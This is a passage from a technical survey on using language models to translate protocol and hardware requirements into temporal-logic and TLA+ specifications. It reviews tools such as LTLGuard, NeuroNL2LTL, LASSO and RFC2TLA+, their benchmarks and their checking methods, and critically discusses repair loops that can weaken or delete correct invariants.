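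Two of the 15 requirements account for about four in ten of the wrong formulas, and both are about permission. One allows a manual override except under two named conditions, *e* and *h*. GPT-5 mini wrote

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

where *a* means that an automatic mode is active and *p* that the override is permitted. This formula states when the override must be available. It says nothing about when it must not be, so a system that always permits the override satisfies it. A formula for the missing part would be G((e ∨ h) → ¬p). Across all six language models, only 17% of the formulas for this requirement were correct.

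The other requirement is that only the person who started a call can talk and everyone else can only listen. Many drafts covered only the speaker or only the listeners, and 27% of all drafts were correct.

These two failures matter more for security protocols than the average does. "The server sends data only if the client has logged in" has the same form as the override rule, and reversing the implication gives a formula that requires the server to send data to clients who have logged in but also allows it to send data to clients who have not. The language models did best on requirements with an explicit trigger and response, or an explicit "until".

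#### How strict was the grading?

The study's scores are not directly comparable with Danso's. The researchers judged the formulas by hand, accepted different readings of ambiguous requirements, and used their own translations only as a guide. This is fairer than comparing each formula with a single reference, but the graders can make mistakes.

In one published example, GPT-5.2 wrote (f ∨ ¬a) → X e for the first requirement. This formula has no leading G, so it applies only to the start of a run. The graders passed every formula for this requirement. The formula may be right if the requirement is about what happens at startup, but if it should hold throughout a run, the graders missed the most common mistake in Greenman's study.

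The recorded errors also differ from those in Danso's study. The most frequent were leaving out part of the requirement (32 formulas) and defining a proposition badly (29). Another 23 formulas could be true when the system violated the requirement. A temporal operator was missing from 18, and only 6 used an operator incorrectly. Either the newer language models have become better at handling operators, or ordinary requirements need fewer difficult combinations of them than Greenman's questions do. Testing the same language models on both the requirements and the questions would show which explanation is right.

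#### No results for the latest language models

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025, appear to be the newest language models with published scores for translating English into LTL. Models released in the second half of 2026 seem to have no published results. *NeuroNL2LTL* is from May 2026, but the only general-purpose language models it compares its system with are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

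The closest recent work is on a different logic, which describes what groups of agents can bring about. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 only as one of six language models that judge whether a translation matches its reference. It relies on such judges because a correct translation may name its propositions and agents differently from the reference, which makes a direct logical comparison impossible. It checks their verdicts against those of human experts.

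Current language models would very likely score higher than the ones in these studies. In Danso's study, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 15% to 32% of the future formulas right and GPT-4o got about half. But a higher average would not show whether models had improved on permission rules. A test for protocol work would need many more of these rules than the two in the August study, reference formulas that several people had checked against the English, and a separate count of the drafts that are too weak.

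## Automatic filters and explanations for drafted formulas

A new protocol usually has no reference formula to compare a drafted formula with. A program can still test the draft for signs of error and help a person read it by explaining it or showing which runs it accepts.

### Tests that need no reference formula

The table gives five tests, using the mail server from the worked example.

| Test | A wrong draft it catches | A wrong draft it lets through |
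|---|---|---|
| Does the formula parse? | G(data → (¬logout S)) | G(data → F login) |
| Does any trace satisfy it? | G ¬data ∧ F data | G(data → F login) |
| Does any trace violate it? | G(login → (F data ∨ G ¬data)) | data → O login |
| Can it hold together with the other rules? | G ¬login, if another rule requires F login | ¬data W login |
| Does it entail a weaker rule that everyone accepts, here ¬data W login? | G(data → F login) | ¬data U login |

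A formula that passes the second test is satisfiable, and one that also passes the third is non-trivial. Given the requirement "after a login, the server may send data", a language model might write the trivial formula in the third row. Every trace satisfies that formula, because data either comes at some point or never comes. The draft data → O login passes the third test because the test considers all possible traces, including traces the mail server never produces, such as those with data at position 0.

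Most security rules only forbid things, and a system that does nothing satisfies all such rules. A set of security rules therefore rarely fails the second and fourth tests. Adding a formula that requires some normal activity, such as F data, makes the fourth test stricter.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, use the fifth test on driving instructions. Their system returns a formula only if it entails every safety rule the system was given. If a formula fails this test, a language model repairs it using a counterexample. All of GPT-4's first drafts violated the rules, but none of the final formulas did.

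A repair can achieve this by dropping part of the task. In the paper's example, the car should first go straight for 200 metres. The repaired formula covers this step with the clause

G(location_start → (F str_200m ∨ G ¬str_200m))

This clause is always true, so the formula no longer requires the step. The third test would not reveal the problem if applied only to the whole formula, because the other clauses do constrain the car, so it is safer to test each clause separately. The fifth test also needs to be run together with the second, because a contradictory formula entails every rule.

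### LTLGuard

Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, combine several of these tests with language models small enough to run on a company's own computers, so that confidential requirements need not leave the building. The system works in five steps:

1. It searches a store of 137 English sentences with LTL translations for those most similar to the new requirement, and adds them to the prompt. The stored pairs use placeholders such as atom_1, so that the search matches sentence structure rather than subject matter.
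2. The language model writes the formula. At each step, a program called SynCode blocks any next symbol that would break the LTL grammar.
3. A parser checks the result and sends any error message back to the language model.
4. A satisfiability checker called BLACK tests whether the formulas for all the requirements can hold together. If they cannot, it returns a smaller set of formulas that already conflict.
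5. LTLGuard shows the conflict to the engineer and also asks the language model to resolve it.

The last step is risky because, if the requirements really conflict, the language model can remove the conflict only by mistranslating one of them.

#### What each part adds

Andresel and colleagues tested four language models on 70 sentences. Each cell gives the percentage of formulas equivalent to the expected one, with the percentage of well-formed formulas in brackets.

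| Help given | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 68.5 (95.7) | 31.4 (51.4) | 7.1 (10.0) | 24.2 (47.1) |
| grammar in the prompt | 34.2 (57.1) | 5.7 (17.1) | 1.4 (5.7) | 11.4 (35.7) |
| grammar, SynCode | 50.0 (97.1) | 27.1 (85.7) | 5.7 (15.7) | 15.7 (55.7) |
| grammar, SynCode, parser feedback | 52.8 (98.5) | 28.5 (85.7) | 7.1 (42.8) | 13.0 (65.7) |
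| grammar, SynCode, examples | 75.7 (95.7) | 67.1 (92.8) | 38.5 (87.1) | 60.0 (90.0) |
| SynCode, examples, parser feedback | 78.6 (97.1) | 64.2 (92.8) | 40.0 (78.5) | 64.2 (91.4) |
| all four | 74.2 (98.5) | 57.1 (92.8) | 38.5 (92.8) | 35.7 (92.8) |

The retrieved examples improve correctness the most. Adding them to the grammar and SynCode raises the share of correct formulas by 26 to 44 percentage points. Without examples, the grammar and SynCode together produce more well-formed formulas but fewer correct ones than no help. The grammar in the prompt probably causes this drop in correct formulas, since it lowers every score when used alone, but no row gives results for SynCode alone.

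For Qwen2.5-14B, the rise from 68.5% to 78.6% is seven more correct sentences out of 70. Mistral-7B went from five correct sentences to 28. None of the rows includes the satisfiability checker, so the table doesn't measure its value.

The examples help most when the store already contains a near copy of the sentence. On the 36 difficult sentences from nl2spec, Qwen2.5-14B got 75% right with the full store. Fifteen of those sentences had a match in the store, and accuracy fell to 50% when Andresel and colleagues removed the matching examples. They report no such test for the 70 sentences in the table.

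One of the 36 sentences is "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." With the full store, LTLGuard found a near copy and produced the expected G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c). Without it, LTLGuard produced G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c), which many readers would also accept. When the researchers changed the stored formula, the output changed too. A team could use this to have a recurring phrase always read the way it intends, but a mistake in the store would spread to every similar requirement.

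#### A small test of the consistency check

Andresel and colleagues tested the satisfiability checker BLACK on three deliberately conflicting requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. BLACK finds the conflict when the requirements are translated correctly.

They then reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", which the language model translated as G ¬request. This formula forbids requests instead of grants. BLACK again reported a conflict, this time between G ¬request and F request, which points to the mistranslation. Without the third requirement, that a request eventually occurs, the wrong formula would have passed.

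For "requests are never granted", the language model translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". The combined formula is satisfiable, so the conflict went unreported. Joining the formulas with an ordinary program, as SynthTL does, would prevent this error.

The checker cannot detect other errors. In a test of rewordings, LTLGuard translated "No message is left undelivered" as G delivered, which requires a delivery at every step. That formula is well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial.

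### NeuroNL2LTL

*NeuroNL2LTL* trains its own language model, which writes in an intermediate language of English keywords. An ordinary parser then converts the result to LTL. For example, "always, if req, then eventually ack" corresponds to G(req → F ack).

Spot then tests whether the formula is satisfiable and non-trivial. If the formula fails either test or does not parse, a repair step tries simple edits such as adding a bracket or correcting a keyword. If these fail, a small neural network trained on earlier repairs proposes changes to the formula's structure. If that also fails, the system returns nothing.

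The same tests serve as rewards in training. The language model earns points for output that parses and is satisfiable and non-trivial, and loses points for output that needs repair. The reward does not depend on the requirement's meaning, yet this training made more of the model's formulas correct. The table shows the effect of removing each part, measured on the VERIFY dataset.

| Part removed | Formulas equivalent to the reference |
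|---|---|
| none | 27.8% |
| grammar-constrained output | 25.3% |
| repair | 24.1% |
| extra training on technical documents | 22.4% |
| definitions of the propositions | 19.3% |
| rewards from the tests | 18.2% |
| intermediate language | 16.7% |

The paper calls the rewards the largest single contribution, but removing the intermediate language cost more.

Repair added 3.7 points, but only 18.4% of repaired formulas were correct, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair. Engineers can't tell by looking at a formula whether it was repaired, so a tool should mark the ones it has repaired.

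#### How many errors the tests catch

According to the paper, parsing and the two Spot tests caught 28.4% of the wrong formulas, but its other figures suggest a lower share. About 86% of all outputs passed every test, so the roughly 14% that failed make up only 19% of the wrong formulas. By either count, about a third of the formulas that pass are correct, only slightly more than the 27.8% of all outputs that are correct.

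The researchers also examined 100 of the wrong formulas that passed. In 41, an operator had the wrong scope, as when (p U q) → r is written instead of p U (q → r). Another 28 confused similar operators, such as U and W. Formulas with either kind of mistake normally pass these tests because they are still satisfiable and still rule out some behaviors.

### Security properties for chips: LASA and LASSO

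Earlier tools for chip verification often produced vacuous properties. *LASA*, by Ankireddy and colleagues, lists 11 earlier systems based on language models, none of which checked for vacuity. *LASSO*, published later in 2025 by Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, describes the same system as *LASA* and reports the same main results.

GPT-4o wrote 450 security properties for eight chip components, and the researchers judged 377 relevant and correct. The vacuity check removed 20 of these. GPT-4o turned the other 357 into assertions, the form that a chip checker can run, and 348 of those were correct.

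The vacuity check is less reliable than its name suggests, because GPT-4o performs it. The prompt lists nine theorems as "rules" for deciding whether each property is vacuous. Several of the theorems concern how hard vacuity is to compute, so a property cannot obey or break them. The prompt also counts a property as non-vacuous if it fails at least one rule, which contradicts the paper's description of LASSO as discarding properties that violate one. The model checker that LASSO already uses could test vacuity directly.

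The paper's example of a vacuous property requires a counter above 1 to fall by 1 at the next clock tick. If the counter is stuck at 0 or 1, the property tests nothing. But the stuck counter could be the fault, so an engineer should look at such a property before discarding it.

Another of the paper's examples shows what a vacuity check can miss. One prompt contains a sample assertion that is supposed to clear secret data during a reset:

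G(rst_n → secure_data = 0)

The ending "_n" usually marks a signal that is active when low, and LASSO's other assertions follow this convention. If this assertion does too, it requires the data to be zero while the chip is running and requires nothing during a reset. It is not vacuous, because rst_n is true during normal operation. It would fail on a working chip that holds secret data, so somebody would probably notice the error. But if the assertion were used as a sample in a prompt, it could lead the language model to reverse other reset rules.

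LASSO also measures coverage, the share of the design that the assertions exercise, and prompts for more assertions when coverage falls below 80%. Final coverage averaged about 88%. High coverage shows that the assertions depend on much of the design, but they may still state the wrong rules. LASSO also found five bugs in a deliberately flawed chip from a 2024 competition, which is better evidence that its assertions state the right ones. One assertion, which required reads of a secret key's registers to return zero, exposed a leak of the key.

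### The same limit with newer language models

Better language models write fewer malformed formulas but still get the meaning wrong. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write properties for four hardware designs in November 2026, in a language based on past-time temporal logic. All 98 formalizations were well formed, but only 44 (45%) were equivalent to the intended rule. Most of the others had the wrong timing or conditions, or resolved a conflict between requirements differently. An engineer who trusted every property the checker proved would have approved 56 of 244 violated requirements.

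The vacuity check in FCP uses the model checker to look for a run that triggers the property. It caught a mistake in the properties for a queue. The language model had written the specification's rule that "the producer shall not push while full" as an assumption, so the checker ignored every run in which the producer broke the rule, and two properties passed vacuously. The check did not flag the other queue properties, although a second formalization of the same text was stricter on every requirement.

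### Explaining a formula in plain English

Automatic tests cannot determine what a requirement means, so a person has to compare the formula with it. In *Formalizing and validating properties in Asmeta with Large Language Models*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues (2026) propose using a language model to help with this by translating formulas and counterexamples back into English. Asmeta is a set of tools for modelling a system as a state machine and checking it with NuSMV.

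Their example is a clock that counts seconds, minutes and hours. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 Instant for a property stating that when the minutes reach 59, they are 0 in the next state. In LTL, its answer amounts to

G(min = 59 → X (min = 0))

ChatGPT explained this formula accurately, but the property is false. The clock advances one second at a time, so at 59 minutes and 0 seconds the next state still has 59 minutes. The explanation closely matches the original request, so the requester would probably approve it. The model checker would immediately return a counterexample.

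An explanation is more useful when the request was right and the formula is wrong. In NeuroNL2LTL's intermediate language, G(data → F login) becomes "always, if data, then eventually login", and a careful reader can see that the order is backwards. But ¬data U login becomes "not data until login", which would sound right to the many students in *Little Tricky Logic* who read U as W.

Translating a formula into English can also hide scope errors. Under the published translation rules, G(p ∧ q) and (G p) ∧ q both become "always, p and q". The working system presumably adds brackets, since its repair step handles them, but an explanation in ordinary prose would not have any. A language model writing freely could also hide a mistake by describing a likely rule instead of the actual formula.

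### Showing example runs

A person can judge whether a run is acceptable without reading any logic. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels finite runs as acceptable or not, and each label removes every candidate formula inconsistent with it. The user can also answer questions in plain language.

On the mail server, two questions are enough to find the rule among five candidates:

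| Run | The rule | ¬data W login | ¬data U login | G(data → F login) | data → O login |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| login, logout, data | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| login, data | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |

The user rejects the first run, which leaves the rule and G(data → F login). The user accepts the second run, and only the rule is left.

The method can fail if the correct rule is not among the candidates. After the first answer, only G(data → F login) would remain. A program that asks questions only to separate candidates would stop there and return a formula that rejects an ordinary session. The program should therefore also show the user some runs that the last formula accepts and some that it rejects.

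FCP has two language models draft formulas separately, then shows the user a run on which the formulas give different results. In the hardware tests, all 45 disagreements revealed an error in at least one formula. Agreement was less reliable, since the matching formulas were correct in nine cases and wrong in two, where both models misread the same ambiguous sentence.

Such caution creates work for people. With the rule that prevented all false approvals in the hardware tests, FCP accepted only 31 of 104 formalized requirements on correct designs without asking a person. Shashank counted the questions but did not measure how long people took to answer them.

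### Do readers catch more errors?

No published study appears to show that people spot wrong LTL drafts more often when they see an explanation or example runs. NeuroNL2LTL's introduction mentions a human evaluation of its explanations, but the evaluation section describes no participants, task or results. The Asmeta proposal is a proof of concept and includes no user study.

The closest evidence, from *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), is discouraging. The study tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 specifications for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid, and had to decide for each one whether every plan that met it would win, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numerical time limits, and appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision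 trees.

Participants got 45% of the answers right on average, and the format made no significant difference. They tended to approve what they saw, so they usually judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that allowed a loss. Their confidence was nearly the same whether they were right or wrong.

The English text translated each symbol literally, so a good explanation from a language model might help more. The task also differed from checking a draft against a written requirement, and nobody saw example runs of the kind described above. The tendency to approve is still a concern for tools that show an explanation and ask whether it is correct.

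Asking people to label a run before they see whether it satisfies the formula might avoid some of this bias. *Little Tricky Logic* suggests a related exercise for future studies, in which people write some runs that satisfy a formula and others that narrowly violate it. For the mail server, "login, logout, data" would narrowly violate the formula.

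## Authentication invariants drawn from internet standards: RFC2TLA+

SIFT takes its properties from a standard but checks them on an existing design. A new internet protocol may exist only as a document, with no design to check. *RFC2TLA+* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the software engineering conference ASE in October, uses a language model to build the state machine as well. It takes a Request for Comments (RFC), one of the numbered documents that define most internet protocols, and produces a state machine, a set of invariants and a model checker's verdict.

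### TLA+ and TLC

The system's output is in TLA+, a language based on ordinary mathematics that Leslie Lamport designed for describing systems above the level of code. As Lamport explains in *A High-Level View of TLA+*, a specification needs an initial condition, which gives the possible starting states, and a next-state relation, which gives the possible steps. A very small mail server could look like this:

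| Name | Definition |
|---|---|
| Init | state = "Authorization" ∧ authenticated = FALSE |
| Login | state = "Authorization" ∧ state′ = "Transaction" ∧ authenticated′ = TRUE |
| Quit | state = "Transaction" ∧ state′ = "Update" ∧ authenticated′ = authenticated |
| Next | Login ∨ Quit |

A prime marks a variable's value after the step. Quit has to include authenticated′ = authenticated because otherwise, in TLA+, the variable could take any value after the step.

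The model checker TLC starts from the initial states, works out every possible next state and tests each new one against the invariants. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes a search that visits the states nearest the initial ones first, so the counterexample is normally as short as possible. The search ends only if the number of states is finite, so the user sets limits, such as at most three messages in a queue, and a pass covers only the runs within those limits.

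TLC also reports deadlocks, which are states with no possible next step. In the small mail server, "Update" is such a state, but only because the session has ended. *Model Overview Page*, part of TLC's documentation, advises users to turn off the deadlock check for systems that are meant to stop.

The 1999 version of TLC could not check liveness properties. The current version accepts temporal formulas, but RFC2TLA+ uses it only to check invariants and detect deadlocks.

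### Three passes and 22 tools

RFC2TLA+ cuts the standard into segments of 30 sentences. A language model, GPT-5.1 in the main experiments, goes through the segments three times:

1. In the first pass, it records the parties (such as client and server), the channels between them and the states of each party.
2. In the second, it adds the transitions, including the messages, conditions and changes to variables.
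3. In the third, it adds the invariants.

For the second and third passes, the system also retrieves up to three related passages from elsewhere in the document. After each answer, the system shows the language model what has been recorded so far and prompts it for anything missing. This repeats until the model replies that it is done or a fixed limit is reached.

The language model never writes TLA+ itself. It can change the state machine only by calling one of these tools:

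| Purpose | Number of tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| set up the protocol, parties and channels | 3 | add_channel |
| manage states and variables | 5 | add_state |
| manage transitions | 7 | add_receive_transition |
| manage invariants | 5 | add_state_invariant |
| summarise progress or report a fault in the standard | 2 | report_rfc_bug |

An ordinary program checks every call before carrying it out:

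- A transition may refer only to states that already exist.
- Conditions and updates must follow a restricted syntax similar to Python.
- A condition may use the variables of only one party.
- Each transition must give a new value for all of its party's variables. The program marks any that the language model leaves out as unchanged.

If a call fails, the language model receives an error message and can try again. The program rejected 531 of 44,519 calls (1.2%). Some contained conditions that are always true, such as one requiring that x either equals "A" or does not.

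A fixed template then translates the finished state machine into TLA+. Each channel becomes a queue, so sending a message adds it to the end and receiving one removes it from the front.

If TLC reports an error, the language model gets the counterexample, the state machine, the invariants and the relevant part of the standard. It then has up to three rounds to repair its work with the same tools. If it attributes the error to the standard, it calls report_rfc_bug, which ends the repairs and reports the error.

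### From a sentence in POP3 to an invariant

POP3 is a protocol that mail programs use to fetch messages from a server. *Post Office Protocol* (Myers and Rose, 1996) divides a session into three states. A session begins in Authorization, moves to Transaction once the client has logged in, and enters Update when the client quits.

In the first pass, GPT-5.1 creates the client and the server and gives the server its states. In the second, it adds the login messages, such as USER, which names the mailbox. In the third, it reaches this sentence: "The client must now identify and authenticate itself to the POP3 server." It calls add_state_invariant to attach the condition authenticated == True to the Transaction state. In LTL, this is

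G(transaction → authenticated)

The invariant is a sensible reading of the sentence, but it does not yet guarantee that only clients who have logged in can fetch mail. That takes three formulas:

| Formula | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| G(mail → transaction) | the server sends mail while still in Authorization |
| G(transaction → authenticated) | the session enters Transaction with *authenticated* still false |
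| G(authenticated → (¬close S login)) | *authenticated* is true without a login on this connection |

Here *mail* means the server sends a message from the mailbox, *login* means it accepts the client's credentials, and *close* means the connection ends. Together, the three formulas imply G(mail → (¬close S login)), which is the mail-server rule from the worked example with *close* in place of *logout*.

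Only the middle formula is the extracted invariant. Like G(data → auth) in the worked example, it relies on the server's own record being correct. GPT-5.1 may also have written the other two formulas, but the middle one is the only POP3 invariant that Ding and colleagues describe.

It also leaves out part of the standard's condition for entering Transaction. Myers and Rose require the server to lock the mailbox first, so that nothing else can change it during the session. The invariant G(transaction → (authenticated ∧ locked)) would cover both requirements.

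#### Rules about order

A state invariant can describe what is true in the Transaction state but not how the session got there. Three other rules in the POP3 standard show this limitation. In the table, each step is one command with its reply, if any. *userok* means that the server accepts a USER command, *passok* means that it accepts a PASS command, which carries the password, and *quit* means that the client quits from Transaction.

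| Rule | LTL |
|---|---|
| PASS can succeed only immediately after a successful USER | ¬passok ∧ G(¬userok → X ¬passok) |
| a session enters Update only after the client quits | G(update → O quit) |
| a command sent in the wrong state gets an error reply | G(wrong → F error) |

Extra variables, like the earlier flag *requested*, can turn the PASS and Update rules into invariants. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) gives rules for adding such history variables without changing the system's behaviour. In RFC2TLA+, the language model can add variables while it writes the transitions, but during the invariant pass it has only the invariant tools. If a rule turns out during that pass to depend on an earlier event that no variable records, the model cannot add one, at least until a repair round.

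The error-reply rule is a liveness property, so no history variable can turn it into an invariant. An invariant could forbid a positive reply to a misplaced command but could not require a reply. TLC could check the formula directly if the specification included a fairness condition, which prevents the server from waiting forever when it can act.

### Faults planted in the standards

Ding and colleagues tested the system on 14 standards, including those for TCP, SMTP and POP3. They injected faults into the documents instead of the state machines. For the deadlock test, they removed sentences that describe the server's responses. For the bypass test, they added a path around a required step such as authentication. They ran the system three times on each version of each document.

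They also had another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write standards for three fictitious protocols, which GPT-5.1 could not have seen in training.

| Documents | Unchanged version passes | Deadlock found | Bypass found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 real standards | 36 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 36 of 42 |
| POP3, the shortest | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| RTSP, the longest | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 invented standards | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

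Some failures on unchanged standards may be useful to the standards' maintainers. One run on the file transfer protocol FTP ended in a deadlock because the standard does not fully specify what the client should do if the server closes a data connection too early.

Results vary from run to run, so running the system several times is worthwhile. If two failures in three runs count as a fault, all 14 unchanged standards pass, and the system finds all 14 bypasses and 12 of the 14 deadlocks. If a single failure counts, the system finds all 28 faults but also flags six unchanged standards. Each faulty document had only one simple fault, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the system finds subtler mistakes.

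The paper also does not explain how the researchers confirmed that each reported error came from the planted fault. Since 14% of the runs on unchanged standards also failed, a few of the detections may be false alarms unrelated to the planted fault.

The deadlock test can fail to detect a missing response for a reason unrelated to the language model. TLC reports a deadlock only if neither party can act. POP3 allows the server to close a connection that has been idle for at least ten minutes. If the state machine includes this timeout, a client waiting for a reply that never comes does not cause a deadlock, because the server can still close the connection. The formula G(command → F reply) expresses the violated requirement better, but it is a liveness property.

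### One author for both sides of the check

The same language model writes the state machine and the invariant, and TLC checks only whether the state machine satisfies the invariant. TLC can find a bypass only if the language model includes it in the state machine, leaves *authenticated* false along that path, and writes an invariant that the path violates.

Suppose the altered POP3 standard lets a client enter Transaction with a new GUEST command. A language model might add the transition and set *authenticated* to true, as if every client in Transaction had authenticated. The invariant would then hold, and TLC would miss the bypass. If the model left the variable out of the transition, the program would mark it as unchanged, and TLC would find the bypass.

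The language model might also treat the new sentence as a deliberate exception and write an invariant that allows guests. That would be reasonable, because POP3 already offers two ways to log in and permits others.

Ding and colleagues say the system can miss a fault because the language model doesn't extract the faulty transition or because its invariant is too weak. Their example of a missing transition is PPP, a protocol for direct links between two computers, but they report that the system found the planted fault in all six PPP runs. For POP3, they report that GPT-5.1 consistently extracted the authentication invariant. If so, the run that missed the bypass probably went wrong in the state machine or during the repairs.

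#### Repairs that delete the invariant

The repair loop can change either the protocol model or the invariants. For SMTP, the protocol for sending mail, one invariant GPT-5.1 wrote required the client and server to enter their final states at the same moment. This is too strong because messages take time to arrive. TLC returned a counterexample in which one party had finished while a closing message was still on its way to the other. GPT-5.1 removed the unsupported invariants, and TLC then found no errors among 194 distinct states.

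Removing a wrong invariant is better than changing a correct state machine to fit it. But TLC reports "no errors" after a failing invariant is deleted, even if the invariant was correct. A weaker invariant, such as one requiring that the server finish only after receiving the client's QUIT, would have preserved part of the check.

The loop can therefore hide a real fault in a standard. Whether a counterexample leads to a repair or to `report_rfc_bug` depends on where the language model decides the mistake lies. TLC's output looks much the same for a run on the unchanged standard, which should usually end in a repair, as for a run on a faulty one, which should end in a report. A safer version would require a person's approval before deleting or weakening an invariant, and would list all such changes next to the final verdict.

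It would also help to check the invariants one at a time. TLC normally stops at the first violation, so one wrong invariant can use up a repair round while others go untested. *AgentRFC* (2026), a paper on protocols for AI agents, describes running TLC separately for each of 11 invariants, which gives one counterexample for each violated invariant.

#### No attacker in the state machine

A pass is also little evidence that a protocol resists attacks. The state machine contains the parties that the standard describes, connected by queues that keep every message in order. The system's design does not add an intruder who can forge or replay messages, whereas Merz added one for Needham–Schroeder.

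Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *RFCLLM*, recall a flaw in the transport protocol SCTP. Each side picks a number that the other must include in its packets, which makes packets hard to forge. The standard tells an endpoint to answer an unexpected connection request with "the same parameters" it sent earlier, and a reader can easily take this to mean the wrong one of two numbers. An implementer who makes this mistake lets an attacker inject packets and take over the connection. The state machine must include an attacker to show this, because the attack would never occur with only two honest parties.

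### Reading the standard or remembering it

Ding and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1 sometimes leaves out the planted fault because it reproduces the correct protocol from its training data. The altered document would then pass. They saw something similar with another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the altered standard for BGP, which networks use to exchange routes, each side must receive a KEEPALIVE message before it can send one, so neither can start. DeepSeek left out this circular requirement, and TLC found no deadlock.

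To discourage GPT-5.1 from recalling the protocol from memory, the researchers replaced the RFC number and title and masked the protocol's abbreviation in page headers, but they left the body text unchanged. The body of the POP3 standard uses the name "POP3" throughout, including in the sentence the authentication invariant is based on, so GPT-5.1 could identify the protocol by name without having to recognise its structure.

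The invented standards were meant to remove the effect of memory. The system found 89% of the faults in them, compared with 82% in the real ones. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that recall lowers the score on real standards, but the evidence is weak. The detection rate for deadlocks was almost the same in both groups (78% and 79%), so the difference comes from the bypasses, where the system found all nine in the invented standards. If its true detection rate for bypasses were the 86% measured on real standards, it would still find all nine about one time in four. The invented standards were also shorter than most of the real ones.

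For a more direct comparison, Chen and colleagues asked eight language models about the state machines of 16 protocols, giving the models different amounts of help. The table shows how often two of the models correctly named the conditions that cause a given transition.

| Help given | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14% | 24% |
| passages chosen by a language model | 15% | 22% |
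| passages chosen by a person | 23% | 28% |
| the complete transition table | 89% | 92% |

Automatically chosen passages helped very little, so a correct answer about a known protocol is poor evidence that the language model took it from the text. But scores of 14% and 24% suggest that the model would not accurately reproduce a whole standard from memory alone.

A better test would change the names throughout the document and keep the behaviour the same. *ALIAS* (2026) does this to published TLA+ specifications and uses TLC to confirm that a renamed task still has the original behaviour. For POP3, the researchers could rename the protocol, its states and its commands before planting the fault.

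A language model's recall of published standards should matter less for a completely new protocol, and Ding and colleagues suggest using their system to help people draft new standards. Recall could matter more for a revision of an old protocol, because the passages that most need checking are those that changed, and a model is most likely to replace these with the published version.

### Other language models and the effect of each part

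The next table covers the 14 real standards, each in its unchanged version and two with a planted fault. A specification is valid if TLC can run it. The verdict is as expected if an unchanged standard passes or the system detects the planted fault.

| Setup | Runs | Valid specification | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, full system | 126 | 100% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, full system | 126 | 93.7% | 61.9% |
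| Qwen3-235B, full system | 126 | 11.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.1 without retrieved passages | 42 | 97.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.1 without repairs | 42 | 92.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.1 writing TLA+ without the tools | 42 | 47.6% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.1 without checks on tool calls | 42 | 2.4% | 0% |

Qwen failed mostly because it could not keep producing well-formed tool calls over a long session. Nine of its 15 valid specifications gave the expected verdict, close to DeepSeek's rate of 78 out of 118. DeepSeek usually followed the format but misread the protocol.

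Only one specification in 42 was valid without the checks, which is surprising because the program rejected just 1.2% of calls. Large protocols need more than 100 calls, and a single bad one can make the specification unusable. But the automatic completion of missing variables probably accounts for much of the effect. Completions are not counted as rejected calls, and without them TLC cannot work out the next state when a transition omits a variable.

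The repairs are the riskiest part of the system and one of the most useful. Without them, 31% of verdicts were as expected, slightly below the 33% a program would get by passing every document. Ding and colleagues credit TLC's feedback for the improvement with repairs, but they also switched off other corrections in the same test, such as those to disconnected states, so it does not show how much the counterexamples contribute.

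### Errors in the reference state machines

Ding and colleagues also compared their state machines with hand-made ones from the benchmark PSMBench. Shen, Luo and colleagues, in *PSMBENCH*, spent about three days on each protocol and had a second author review the work. Even so, Ding and colleagues found gaps:

- **TCP:** After asking to close a connection, one side may receive a reply that both acknowledges the request and closes the other direction. The standard then sends it straight to the state TIME_WAIT. The reference has no such transition.
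- **NNTP**, a protocol for newsgroups: The reference makes the client select a group, then an article, then read the headers. The standard allows these commands in other orders and includes further commands that the reference omits.
- **POP3:** The reference leaves out the commands TOP and UIDL. The standard lists both as optional, so this is an incomplete model more than a wrong one.

Chen and colleagues, who started from the PSMBench state machines, also corrected errors and omissions in them. Their NNTP state machine has 14 transitions, PSMBench's has 16, and RFC2TLA+'s has 201. The difference is too large to be due only to mistakes, and people also disagree about how much detail a state machine should have.

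The extraction scores are hard to interpret. On average, RFC2TLA+ found 84% of the reference transitions, but only 49% of the transitions it extracted matched one in the reference. Ding and colleagues say that many of the unmatched transitions are correct, but they don't say how many. The rest could affect the verdict, since an invented transition can cause a false alarm or hide a real deadlock by adding a way out of it.

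PSMBench contains only states and transitions, so it provides no reference to compare the invariants with. Ding and colleagues do not report how many invariants their system wrote or how many of them a person would accept. The planted bypasses are the main evidence that the invariants are strong enough to detect a flaw, and they test only one required step in each standard.

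## Access rules of home devices and AI agents: LL-Verifier and A2ABreak

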